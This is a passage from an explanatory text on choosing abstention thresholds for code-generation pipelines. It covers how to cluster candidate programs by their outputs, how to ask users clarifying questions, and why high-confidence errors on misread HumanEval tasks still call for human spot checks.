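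The best threshold is 0.9 when mistakes are serious and 0.5 when they are minor. The `mean_of_last` group has a share of 0.6, so it would be worth returning only when mistakes are minor. The sample is small, and 76 right out of 80 is consistent with a true rate of 88% to 98%. The team should therefore check the chosen threshold on new tasks, and repeat the exercise when it changes the model or the kind of work.

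After abstaining, the pipeline can continue the task by asking the user about the input that separated the groups, such as what `mean_of_last([2, 4], 3)` should return. An answer of 3.0 would rule out the six candidates in the largest group and the off-by-one candidate, leaving the group of three. The pipeline can save that answer as a trusted test.

This works only if the groups differ. On four HumanEval tasks, Ravuri and Amarasinghe's method returned wrong programs with high confidence because the model had misread the request. After they added one clarifying sentence to each description, the model solved all four with high confidence. When a mistake would have serious consequences, the user should therefore check a few outputs for unusual inputs even if every candidate agrees.
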